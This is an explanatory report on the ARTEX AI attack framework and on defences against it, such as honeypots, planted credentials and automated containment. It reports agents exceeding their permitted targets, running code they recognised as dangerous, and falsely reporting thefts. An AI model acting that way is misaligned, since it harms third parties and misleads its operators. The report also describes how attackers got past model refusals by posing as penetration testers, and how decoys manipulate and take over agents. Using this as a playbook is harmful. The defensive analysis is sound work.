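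This measure has limits because backup software needs broad access to a customer's data. Customers can still restrict where the software signs in from, if their cloud service allows this for a supplier's application. A rule that accepted sign-ins only from the backup service's usual addresses, inside Microsoft's cloud, would have blocked the attackers' sign-ins.

#### Alerts for new credentials and administrator roles

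Microsoft's Defender security software has an alert for an application that gives itself the Global Administrator role. The alert deserves an immediate response, because there is seldom a good reason for this and the ConnectWise attackers added new secrets within minutes of the role change.

Broader alerts produce more false alarms because some applications, probably including ConnectWise's, give themselves lesser administrator roles in normal use. A security team could reduce the noise by prioritizing the sequence seen in the attack, in which an application gained an administrator role and then added secrets to other applications.

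#### Barriers inside the network

If the agents still get in, defenders can try to stop them from reaching other systems. CISA recommends dividing a network into separate parts, so that an attacker who controls a website's server can't move directly to the payroll database. Microsoft also advises organisations to restrict which outside addresses a web server can contact, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). This would make it harder for a group such as Storm-3358 to download remote-control software to a captured server or send it commands.

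Protection software should cover every server, including those that seem unreachable from the internet, because attackers such as Vapor Panda look for machines without it.

In its annual security report, published on 1 October, Microsoft blames much of the problem on "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company therefore recommends working out in advance what an attacker could reach from each exposed system or stolen password. Defenders then know which permissions to remove first, and the response team knows where to look after a break-in.

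### Deceiving the agents

ARTEX's agents examine almost everything they find, and defenders can exploit this by giving them false things to find. Microsoft recommends four kinds of deception:

- **Decoy systems**, also called honeypots, look like real servers but have no legitimate users, so almost any activity on them is suspicious.
- **Planted credentials**, or honeytokens, are false passwords or keys that raise an alarm when someone tries them.
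- **Deliberately slow responses**, or tarpits, keep an agent waiting for an answer.
- **False evidence of success**, which Microsoft calls a "fake win", leads an agent to believe that it has reached its goal and can stop.

A company can detect intruders by putting a false database password in an old settings file on its web server. Employees have no reason to open the file. An agent that breaks in will probably find the password and try it, since ARTEX's workers collect credentials and the planner uses them. The attempt fails, but it alerts the company that someone is on the server.

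Defenders learn little about a particular attack from an alarm on a key planted in public code, because many people and programs search GitHub for keys. A key hidden on an internal server produces far fewer false alarms. Organisations can also plant false settings for their own AI tools, as Zeltser explains in *Articles on Deception*, because an intruder may inspect those settings to find other services.

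#### How well does deception work?

Microsoft found that deception reduced attack traffic and detected attacks with high precision. @IT gives no figure for either result, so it's hard to tell how large the benefit was. Traffic could also have fallen because the agents moved to other targets or had found what they wanted.

ARTEX agents sent records to Amazon's imitation language model services. Black Engineer reports that these records revealed, for example, a campaign that used live deepfake video to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. This shows that decoys can reveal what attackers are doing, but not that they stop attacks.

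Defenders could also end an attack early by showing the agent convincing false evidence that it has succeeded. Some agents have been fooled this way by accident, reporting cryptocurrency thefts that had not happened because a website returned the word "success". But an operator who checks the result will notice an empty wallet and can start again.

Slowing an agent down probably hurts attackers more than raising their costs, because the models are so cheap. ARTEX runs three workers at once by default, so a slow decoy that ties up one worker cuts the installation's capacity by a third until that worker stops working on it. The NCSC also notes that decoys can use up an agent's limited number of attempts.

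Defenders will need to change their decoys regularly, because if many companies use the same one, attackers can teach their agents to recognise it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned in a draft briefing that decoys must develop along with the attack frameworks. The briefing drew partly on a private meeting with more than 800 heads of security, some of whose organisations had already suffered such attacks.

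### Turning ARTEX against its operator

Researchers at the security company NebuSec built decoys that take over the machine running ARTEX. The decoys imitate company systems and contain booby-trapped files. When an agent downloads and examines one of these files, the file runs the researchers' program on the attacker's machine.

In the main tests, the decoys gained full control of ARTEX's working environment in 33 of 36 runs, once in 27 seconds, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (2026). NebuSec's attempts to attack the agents with text alone all failed.

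| Method | Model | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of booby-trapped decoy | DeepSeek | 18 | 18 |
| Six kinds of booby-trapped decoy | GPT-5.6 | 18 | 15 |
| A seventh decoy, imitating a company's programming kit | Not broken down by model | 8 | 8 |
| Hostile instructions written for the model to read | Not broken down by model | 8 | 0 |
| Text designed to make a program run hidden commands | Not broken down by model | 17 | 0 |

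Hostile instructions like these are called prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to send its passwords to a certain address. Eight failed attempts don't prove that ARTEX resists prompt injection, because a method that works 30 percent of the time would fail eight times in a row about 6 percent of the time. But the booby-trapped files were clearly far more effective.

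#### Why the traps worked

Some of the decoys exploited a flaw in a tool the agents use. Others relied on file types that can run a program when opened. The rest gave the agent a reason to run unknown code, such as access to a working account. In those tests, the agents recognised the danger but ran the code anyway to pursue their goal.

A trap that catches one ARTEX worker can expose the whole operation, because the controlling program, all the workers and their commands run in one environment with full administrator rights. That environment also holds the operator's keys for language models and the password to the database of findings.

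The workers also can't warn each other immediately. In some tests, one worker recorded that a file was dangerous and another opened it anyway. Some agents reported the takeover of their own machine as a weakness in the target.

Lawful users' agents face the same risk if they read files from strangers. Even an agent that refuses hostile instructions is exposed if opening a file is enough to run a program. NebuSec recommends handling such files in a separate, disposable environment with no passwords and limited internet access. A company that tests its own systems with ARTEX should take the same precautions, especially since the agents went beyond their permitted targets in six of the 36 runs. In some of those runs, they contacted real outside websites or cloud services.

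#### Legal and practical limits

A victim who takes over an attacker's machine may be breaking the law. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without permission and has no general exception for self-defence. A trap that the attacker has to open may be easier to defend in court than a direct break-in, but it still runs a program on someone else's computer.

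That computer may not belong to the attacker. Hackers often work from hijacked machines, so a trap could damage a hospital server they had taken over. It could also catch a lawful tester or a researcher's runaway agent, like the one that entered WorkOS.

The traps have also had little success outside the laboratory so far. NebuSec put its decoys on its own website on 15 November and had confirmed five takeovers by the end of the month, two involving ARTEX and three involving an unidentified framework. In all five, the researchers gained only limited rights, not the full control they had in their tests. Attackers can also adopt the protections that NebuSec recommends to lawful users. For most organisations, a decoy that only raises an alarm offers much of the benefit with far less risk.

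### Containing an attack within minutes

Containment means stopping an attacker from going further, for example by suspending a compromised account or disconnecting a server. Roth notes that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. In the five-minute GitHub case, the theft would already have been under way 55 minutes before that decision.

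Microsoft therefore recommends turning on automatic attack disruption in Defender XDR, its system for combining alerts from accounts, computers and email, Infobae reports. When the system detects an attack in progress with high confidence, it acts without waiting for a person. This matters most in attacks that take minutes. If attackers need almost three hours to gain privileged access, as in some of Storm-0940's intrusions, a prepared team may still have time to stop them.

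Automated defenses can also do damage, for example by wrongly shutting down a hospital's booking system. Attackers might provoke such a shutdown on purpose. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do, more because of concerns like these than because of technical difficulties.

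The NCSC suggests starting with the actions that carry the least risk, which often means having AI advise a person. But advice alone won't stop a five-minute theft. A reasonable compromise is to automate actions that are narrow and easy to reverse, and to leave the larger ones to people:

| Action | If the alarm is false | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| End a user's session and require a new sign-in | The user loses a minute | Software |
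| Suspend a secret that an application has just added | One new connection stops working | Software |
| Disconnect one web server | One service goes down | Software for some servers, staff for others |
| Shut off a backup service for every customer | Nobody can make or restore backups | Senior staff, under a plan agreed beforehand |

ConnectWise faced the last of these decisions in October and shut off Cloud Backup almost two days after the attackers' sweep began. Shutting it off sooner would have given the attackers less time to use the stolen credentials, but the sweep was over within two and a half hours.

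Many organisations aren't ready to decide quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance found that response teams expect one incident at a time, that approval chains still require a person's signature, and that companies can't buy a new defence within two to four weeks. It says business leaders must decide who has authority to act and which decisions to hand to AI agents. A company can do much of this without new technology, for example by letting the employee on night duty disconnect a server without a director's approval.

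#### Keeping the evidence

Careless containment can destroy the logs investigators need to find out what the attackers did. Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026) reports that Microsoft told organisations affected by the ConnectWise attack to save their records of sign-ins, account changes and applications' access to data before changing anything. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the FBI has asked victims of ARTEX for similar records, including sign-in logs and traces of the language models involved.

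Saving logs by hand before containing an attack could give a fast attacker the minutes they need. An organisation can avoid this delay by continuously copying its logs to a separate system that an intruder can't easily reach. Responders can then contain the attack without stopping to save evidence first.

Without such copies, the response team should stop the attackers in ways that preserve the evidence, such as suspending an account instead of deleting it or disconnecting a server instead of wiping it. The team also has to look for secrets that the attackers planted in other applications.

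### Are these attacks easy to spot?

Help Net Security reports that the NCSC considers frameworks like ARTEX easier to detect because they put speed before stealth. The traffic they produce is easier to detect, but defenders don't always notice it in time. WorkOS acknowledged that it was slow to detect the agent in its systems, and the attack at Barracuda lasted 44 hours.

Some fast attacks also produce little activity at each victim. The ConnectWise attackers spread their rapid sign-ins across many customers, so a single customer might have seen only one or two, from an application it already trusted. Huntress could see the pattern because it watches many customers at once. A small company looking only at its own logs would have had to notice the unusual address.

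Published cases also give a distorted picture because they include only attacks that someone noticed. They would leave out attacks by an operator who used ARTEX slowly and carefully enough to avoid detection.

#### Will the attacks become quieter?

The NCSC expects that future frameworks may be built for stealth. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that Chinese state groups mostly seek long-term, hidden access to government networks and critical infrastructure, so they have a good reason to want such frameworks. An operator could also slow down the existing software, because its code is public.

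The closest published example of a slower attack is the CyberStrikeAI case, in which the agent took three to four days to reach administrator accounts at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Kaspersky found signs of Chinese-speaking operators but did not link them to any known group, so the case isn't evidence of slow AI attacks by the Chinese state.

It is also only a partial example of a stealthy agent, because the two weeks of silence came before the hackers installed the agent, which then worked in bursts. Help Net Security reports that the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out commands from the attackers' server. This made the attack harder to recognise, because defenders who examined that machine would have found an ordinary remote-control program.

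Slowing down to avoid detection delays password guessing much more than it delays sign-ins with stolen credentials. Storm-0940 made about 151,000 password guesses against 327 accounts in five days. At one guess per account per day, the pace it used in its earlier attacks through hijacked routers, the same number would take more than 15 months. With stolen credentials, the group could have spread its sign-ins to 2,250 tenants over a week by trying one about every four and a half minutes, and few alarms that look for bursts would have gone off.

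Defenders who look only for unusual speed would therefore miss the attackers with the best stolen keys. However fast or slowly an agent works, trying a planted password sets off an alarm, and an application that suddenly gains administrator rights is suspicious.

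## Can governments and AI companies keep ARTEX out of attackers' hands?

Governments and AI companies probably can't keep ARTEX out of attackers' hands, but they can make it harder and more expensive to use. Nobody can recall the copies that remained after Autumn-27 withdrew the original from GitHub. AI companies have more influence, because ARTEX can't plan an attack without a language model and a company can refuse to supply one. Attackers get around a refusal by switching suppliers, using stolen keys or running a model themselves. Governments have mostly issued warnings, which help potential victims but don't restrict the software.

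### Which models do attackers use?

In its alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX servers controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. According to The Vanguard USA, the FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, their relatively low cost, and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Guardrails are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

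The words "when framed for penetration testing" matter because a model might refuse to help someone rob a bank but agree to test the bank's website on the bank's behalf. The FBI did not say that the DeepSeek models have no safeguards.

The finding may rest on a small sample. The alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. One of those reports may be Check Point's study of ten exposed ARTEX servers, which also found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common. Operators who protect their servers better may choose different models.

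Attackers prefer DeepSeek but don't depend on it, because ARTEX can also use Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, xAI's Grok and other Chinese models such as GLM and Kimi. The attacker behind the South Korean bank thefts ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model but also used Claude Code, partly with Grok.

### What can AI companies do?

#### Refuse requests

A model has trouble telling a crime from a lawful test because both involve the same steps. A tester and a thief might each ask it to check whether a website's upload form accepts programs. Only the tester has the owner's permission, which the model can't verify from the request.

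Attackers have used this pretext on American models too. The Chinese state group that Anthropic caught in 2025 got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Newer models may be harder to fool, but one ARTEX operator switched to Chinese models after Opus 5.5 refused to help.

Research from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that refusals will never be completely reliable. It argues that no finite set of guardrails can defend against every prompt designed to defeat them, according to Darktrace's *NIST Just Proved It* (2026). Darktrace sells software that looks for unusual behaviour, so it benefits from the idea that fixed rules aren't enough. Even if some prompt will always work, refusals still have value because an attacker may need a lot of time and skill to find it.

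A company can also reserve the riskiest kinds of help for customers it has identified as professional testers. This works only if attackers can't get equally useful help elsewhere, and it doesn't stop someone who steals a tester's account.

#### Detect misuse and close accounts

Anthropic has published the most about this. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it used each case to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared what it learned with authorities and other companies. The report came out almost a month before CrowdStrike's first report on ARTEX.

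The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations, often with people overseeing it. One group, which resembled the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard, used AI to build a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software recognised it. Anthropic chose notable cases, not typical ones, so the report doesn't show what share of misuse the company catches.

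Detection may also have to change. Anthropic found that the techniques people ask a model about had been the best way to identify the most dangerous users, but it expects this signal to become less useful as more people ask about the same techniques. It expects the better sign to be the harness a user has built around the model to link the stages of an attack. A single ARTEX request might only be about how to read a list of programs on a server, but thousands of related requests could reveal a break-in, unless ARTEX had split them between several suppliers.

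A user whose account is closed can open another. Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities between May and July 2026. The accounts exchanged more than 151 million messages and replies with Claude, or roughly 43,000 each. That operation did not involve ARTEX, but a hacking group would need far fewer accounts.

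Some attackers use other people's accounts. Malware on customers' computers copied cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*. A thief with a copied cookie can use the account without the password or a second proof of identity. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded the charges it could trace. But malware still on the computer can copy a new cookie the next time the customer signs in.

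Engadget also reports that Unit 42 traced hijacked accounts to resellers known as "transfer stations", which pool the accounts and sell access to AI models below the normal price. An attacker who buys from a reseller doesn't need an account with the AI company.

#### Share warnings

A company that blocks an attacker can warn others before the attacker moves to them. This would counter ARTEX's ability to switch suppliers, but only if the next supplier receives the warning and acts on it.

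US competition law may discourage some of this cooperation. Lawfare describes a bill that would let AI companies share information about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Without the bill, such sharing could break the laws against collusion between competitors. The bill addresses distillation, so it may not cover companies that share warnings about hackers.

Cooperation between American and Chinese companies would be even harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. The articles on the FBI's alert in The Vanguard USA and Infosecurity Magazine do not quote a response from DeepSeek or xAI.

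#### The limits with open-weight models

None of these measures works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. The model's developer has no account to close and never sees the requests. The attacker can also alter the model to remove its refusals.

Running the largest models takes expensive equipment, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *US allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*. At one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, as much as 175 ordinary 16-gigabyte laptops have. So many attackers will use a smaller model or pay someone else to run a large one.

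Other companies can sell access to an open-weight model without its developer's involvement, so the FBI's finding about DeepSeek's models doesn't show how many of the attackers' requests reached DeepSeek itself. If most went through those companies, stricter checks at DeepSeek would do little to limit attackers' use of its existing models.

Companies that rent out servers could also shut down those used in attacks. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that the security company Arctic Wolf found that attackers ran AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX, on Alibaba's cloud service. After a complaint, a hosting company has to establish that the customer isn't a lawful tester before it shuts down the server, and an attacker can rent another one elsewhere.

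There are many servers to check. After the FBI's alert, Arete, a company that helps organisations recover from cyberattacks, was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host ARTEX. That is more than twice the number of open consoles in earlier counts, but Arete's figure includes unconfirmed cases, so it isn't evidence that use doubled.

### How stolen AI keys paid for more theft

From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys captured requests containing ARTEX agents' own records, CJ Moses wrote on the company's security blog. The decoys belong to MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of systems that imitate real ones. The records revealed a large operation to steal access keys for AI models. Cybernews describes how it worked:

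1. The agents looked for AI applications that organisations had left exposed on the internet. These included gateways such as LiteLLM, which connect a company's software to language models.
2. They took the access keys they found and checked which ones worked.
3. They added the working keys to a shared pool.
4. The attackers used the pool to pay for the models that directed the search for more keys.

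Suppose a furniture shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions through a gateway. If the agents steal the gateway's key, the shop pays for the hackers' requests, and the AI company sees those requests as coming from the shop. Cancelling the key stops the hackers but also disables the chatbot until the shop installs a new key.

Attackers can run ARTEX very cheaply on DeepSeek's models, so saving money may not have been the main attraction of a stolen key. A stolen key can also give them access to more expensive models under someone else's name.

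#### How the decoys captured the records

During their search, the agents probably found decoys that imitated language model services and added them to the pool. ARTEX then sent requests to the decoys as if they were real models.

Because ARTEX sends background with every request, each request to a decoy gave Amazon part of the campaign's records.

In one campaign, the operators told the agents to go through a fixed list of countries, prioritize companies' working systems over personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Some instructions excluded government websites and targets in mainland China.

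#### What the records establish

The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them. Amazon notified customers who might be affected.

Moses's post says the decoys captured requests from 3 October to 5 November. Cybernews presents those dates as the start of the campaign and the day Amazon disrupted it, but the campaign may have started earlier, and the dates don't show that it stopped.

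Amazon judged with moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were responsible, based on the language of the instructions, the time zone settings, the targets, and tools used mostly by Chinese-linked groups. This evidence doesn't show that the groups work for the state. The order to avoid government websites fits criminals better than spies, who often want access to government systems. Avoiding mainland China fits both, since criminals there would have good reason not to attract their own police's attention.

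#### The growing threat to AI systems

Attacks on AI systems, not only those using ARTEX, increased sharply during 2026. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first quarter and 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Attempts against other technologies rose by about 80 percent. Nearly half of the attack methods aimed at AI software used flaws made public that year, so part of the rise may reflect the discovery of new flaws.

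Attackers also found new systems faster. In 2024, the first attempt to exploit AI software on a new decoy typically came after 19.5 hours. In 2026, it came after 107 minutes, and in the fastest case after 87 seconds. If a developer puts a gateway online without a password, even for an afternoon's test, attackers could therefore steal its keys before the test ends.

Amazon advises companies to add sign-in and network controls before they connect AI systems to the internet, and to give those systems only the permissions they need. These measures protect the companies' data and keep attackers from using models for free.

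### What have governments done?

The FBI's alert of 13 November described ARTEX, recommended defences and asked victims for evidence. On 5 December, the FBI warned more broadly about AI tools that carry out several stages of an attack with little human involvement. According to LB.ua, citing Bloomberg, the FBI said hackers had used these tools since at least October against critical infrastructure, government bodies and law enforcement. The FBI advised organisations to focus particularly on online services, cloud systems, and employee and supplier portals.

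South Korea's Financial Services Commission responded to the bank thefts with a consumer alert on 6 October. It told customers of the affected firms to watch for phishing and loan scams, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A criminal who knows that someone recently applied for a loan can convincingly pose as the lender, even without a password or card number. India's national cyber response team warned financial and cryptocurrency firms on 4 November.

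On 21 May, before ARTEX was public, New York's financial regulator warned companies that AI models able to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed would soon be more widely available. According to the National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*, a companion letter listed ways to reduce the number of exposed systems, detect attacks and recover from them. The letters created no new legal duties, but the regulator may later ask companies whether they considered the advice.

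These notices tell potential victims how to protect themselves, but they don't take ARTEX away from attackers. Arrests can stop attackers directly, as when South Korean police detained seven suspected members of a gang that used ARTEX. But suspects in another country are much harder to arrest, and a state is unlikely to hand over its own spies.

In May, US and Chinese delegations also discussed best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such an agreement might help against criminals but would not cover state groups such as Salt Typhoon. It could also miss much of ARTEX's use, because attackers often choose cheap models over the most powerful ones.

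### Are Chinese models to blame?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks governments and AI companies can keep ARTEX out of attackers' hands. On 12 November, he said Iran had used "a Chinese model" in cyberattacks that shut down refrigeration at French supermarkets, and that Chinese models were dangerous because they had no guardrails. On 20 November, he told CNBC that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models. Freedom Bunker notes that Bessent gave no evidence for the claim about Iran and that Chinese state media denied it.

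The FBI's finding supports the narrower claim that Chinese models are the most common on the ARTEX servers that attackers control, but not Bessent's claim about all AI attacks. A Chinese state group used Claude in 2025, and Anthropic has since disrupted other attacks that used its models, including the one that resembled Midnight Blizzard's work.

DeepSeek's models attract attackers because of their low price as well as their lack of safeguards. Stronger safeguards would make the models less attractive, but some attackers would probably switch to other open-weight models or strip the safeguards out.

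Bessent has also accused Chinese companies of copying American models, a separate issue from cyberattacks. He threatened sanctions in July and said the US government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. In Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the trade researcher Zhou Mi replied that some US officials were making groundless claims out of anxiety about China's progress.

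Copying a model through distillation could still affect safety if the new model learns the original's skills without learning when to refuse. The White House said in April that distillation can remove guardrails, but Axios reports that it meant guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The White House's claim is therefore not evidence that distillation made DeepSeek's models more willing to help hackers.

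Bessent has suggested that companies using Chinese models might have to tell their customers. Such a rule could help customers judge a product's risks, but a hacker running ARTEX would have no reason to obey it.

### Should developers publish attack tools and open-weight models?

#### The case for restrictions

If Autumn-27 had first offered ARTEX only to known testers, as ThreatBook says it does with ARTEX Pro, some attackers would have had to wait for a leak or build their own tool. Even a few months' delay could have given organisations time to test their own systems with ARTEX and fix the flaws it found.

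Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, which is another reason for caution. When a developer discovers that a model on its own service is helping criminals, it can change the model for everyone. If the model is open-weight, the developer can improve the next version, but people can keep using the old one.

#### The case for open access

Lawful testers and defenders need realistic tools. WorkOS has run ARTEX against its own systems, and NebuSec was able to develop its traps because it could run the software. Free tools matter most to small organisations that can't afford regular professional tests.

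TechRadar points out that attackers also misuse Cobalt Strike and ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote-access product. A ban on every program that criminals find useful would therefore include much of the software that security testers and IT departments rely on.

Restrictions on one tool might achieve little, because attackers have others. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how a suspected China-linked group attacked Asian technology firms. The group gave an AI agent open-source tools and a memory system, and also used a multi-agent framework for penetration tests. The hearing was in June, the month before ARTEX came out.

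Open-weight models have similar benefits for defenders. A hospital can use one to check its network for weaknesses without sending a list of them to an outside company, and a security tester can use one when a commercial model refuses a legitimate request. Lawfare notes that American companies increasingly rely on open-weight models, and that the best come from some of the Chinese companies the United States might want to punish. Bessent has also said that the administration supports open-source models and objects only to theft.

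#### Why timing matters

Restrictions make the most sense before a tool is published, when its developer can still decide who gets it. Once thousands of people have copies, a ban mainly affects those who obey it. So it is too late to keep ARTEX from attackers, but developers can still be careful about who gets future tools.

How much a delay would achieve depends on what attackers can already get. Holding back another framework as good as ARTEX would make little difference, because several are already public. There would be a stronger case for restricting the release of a framework that could break into well-defended networks unnoticed. Similarly, a new open-weight model adds little risk if it is no better at hacking than those already available, but a much better one could give every ARTEX user new abilities on the day it comes out.
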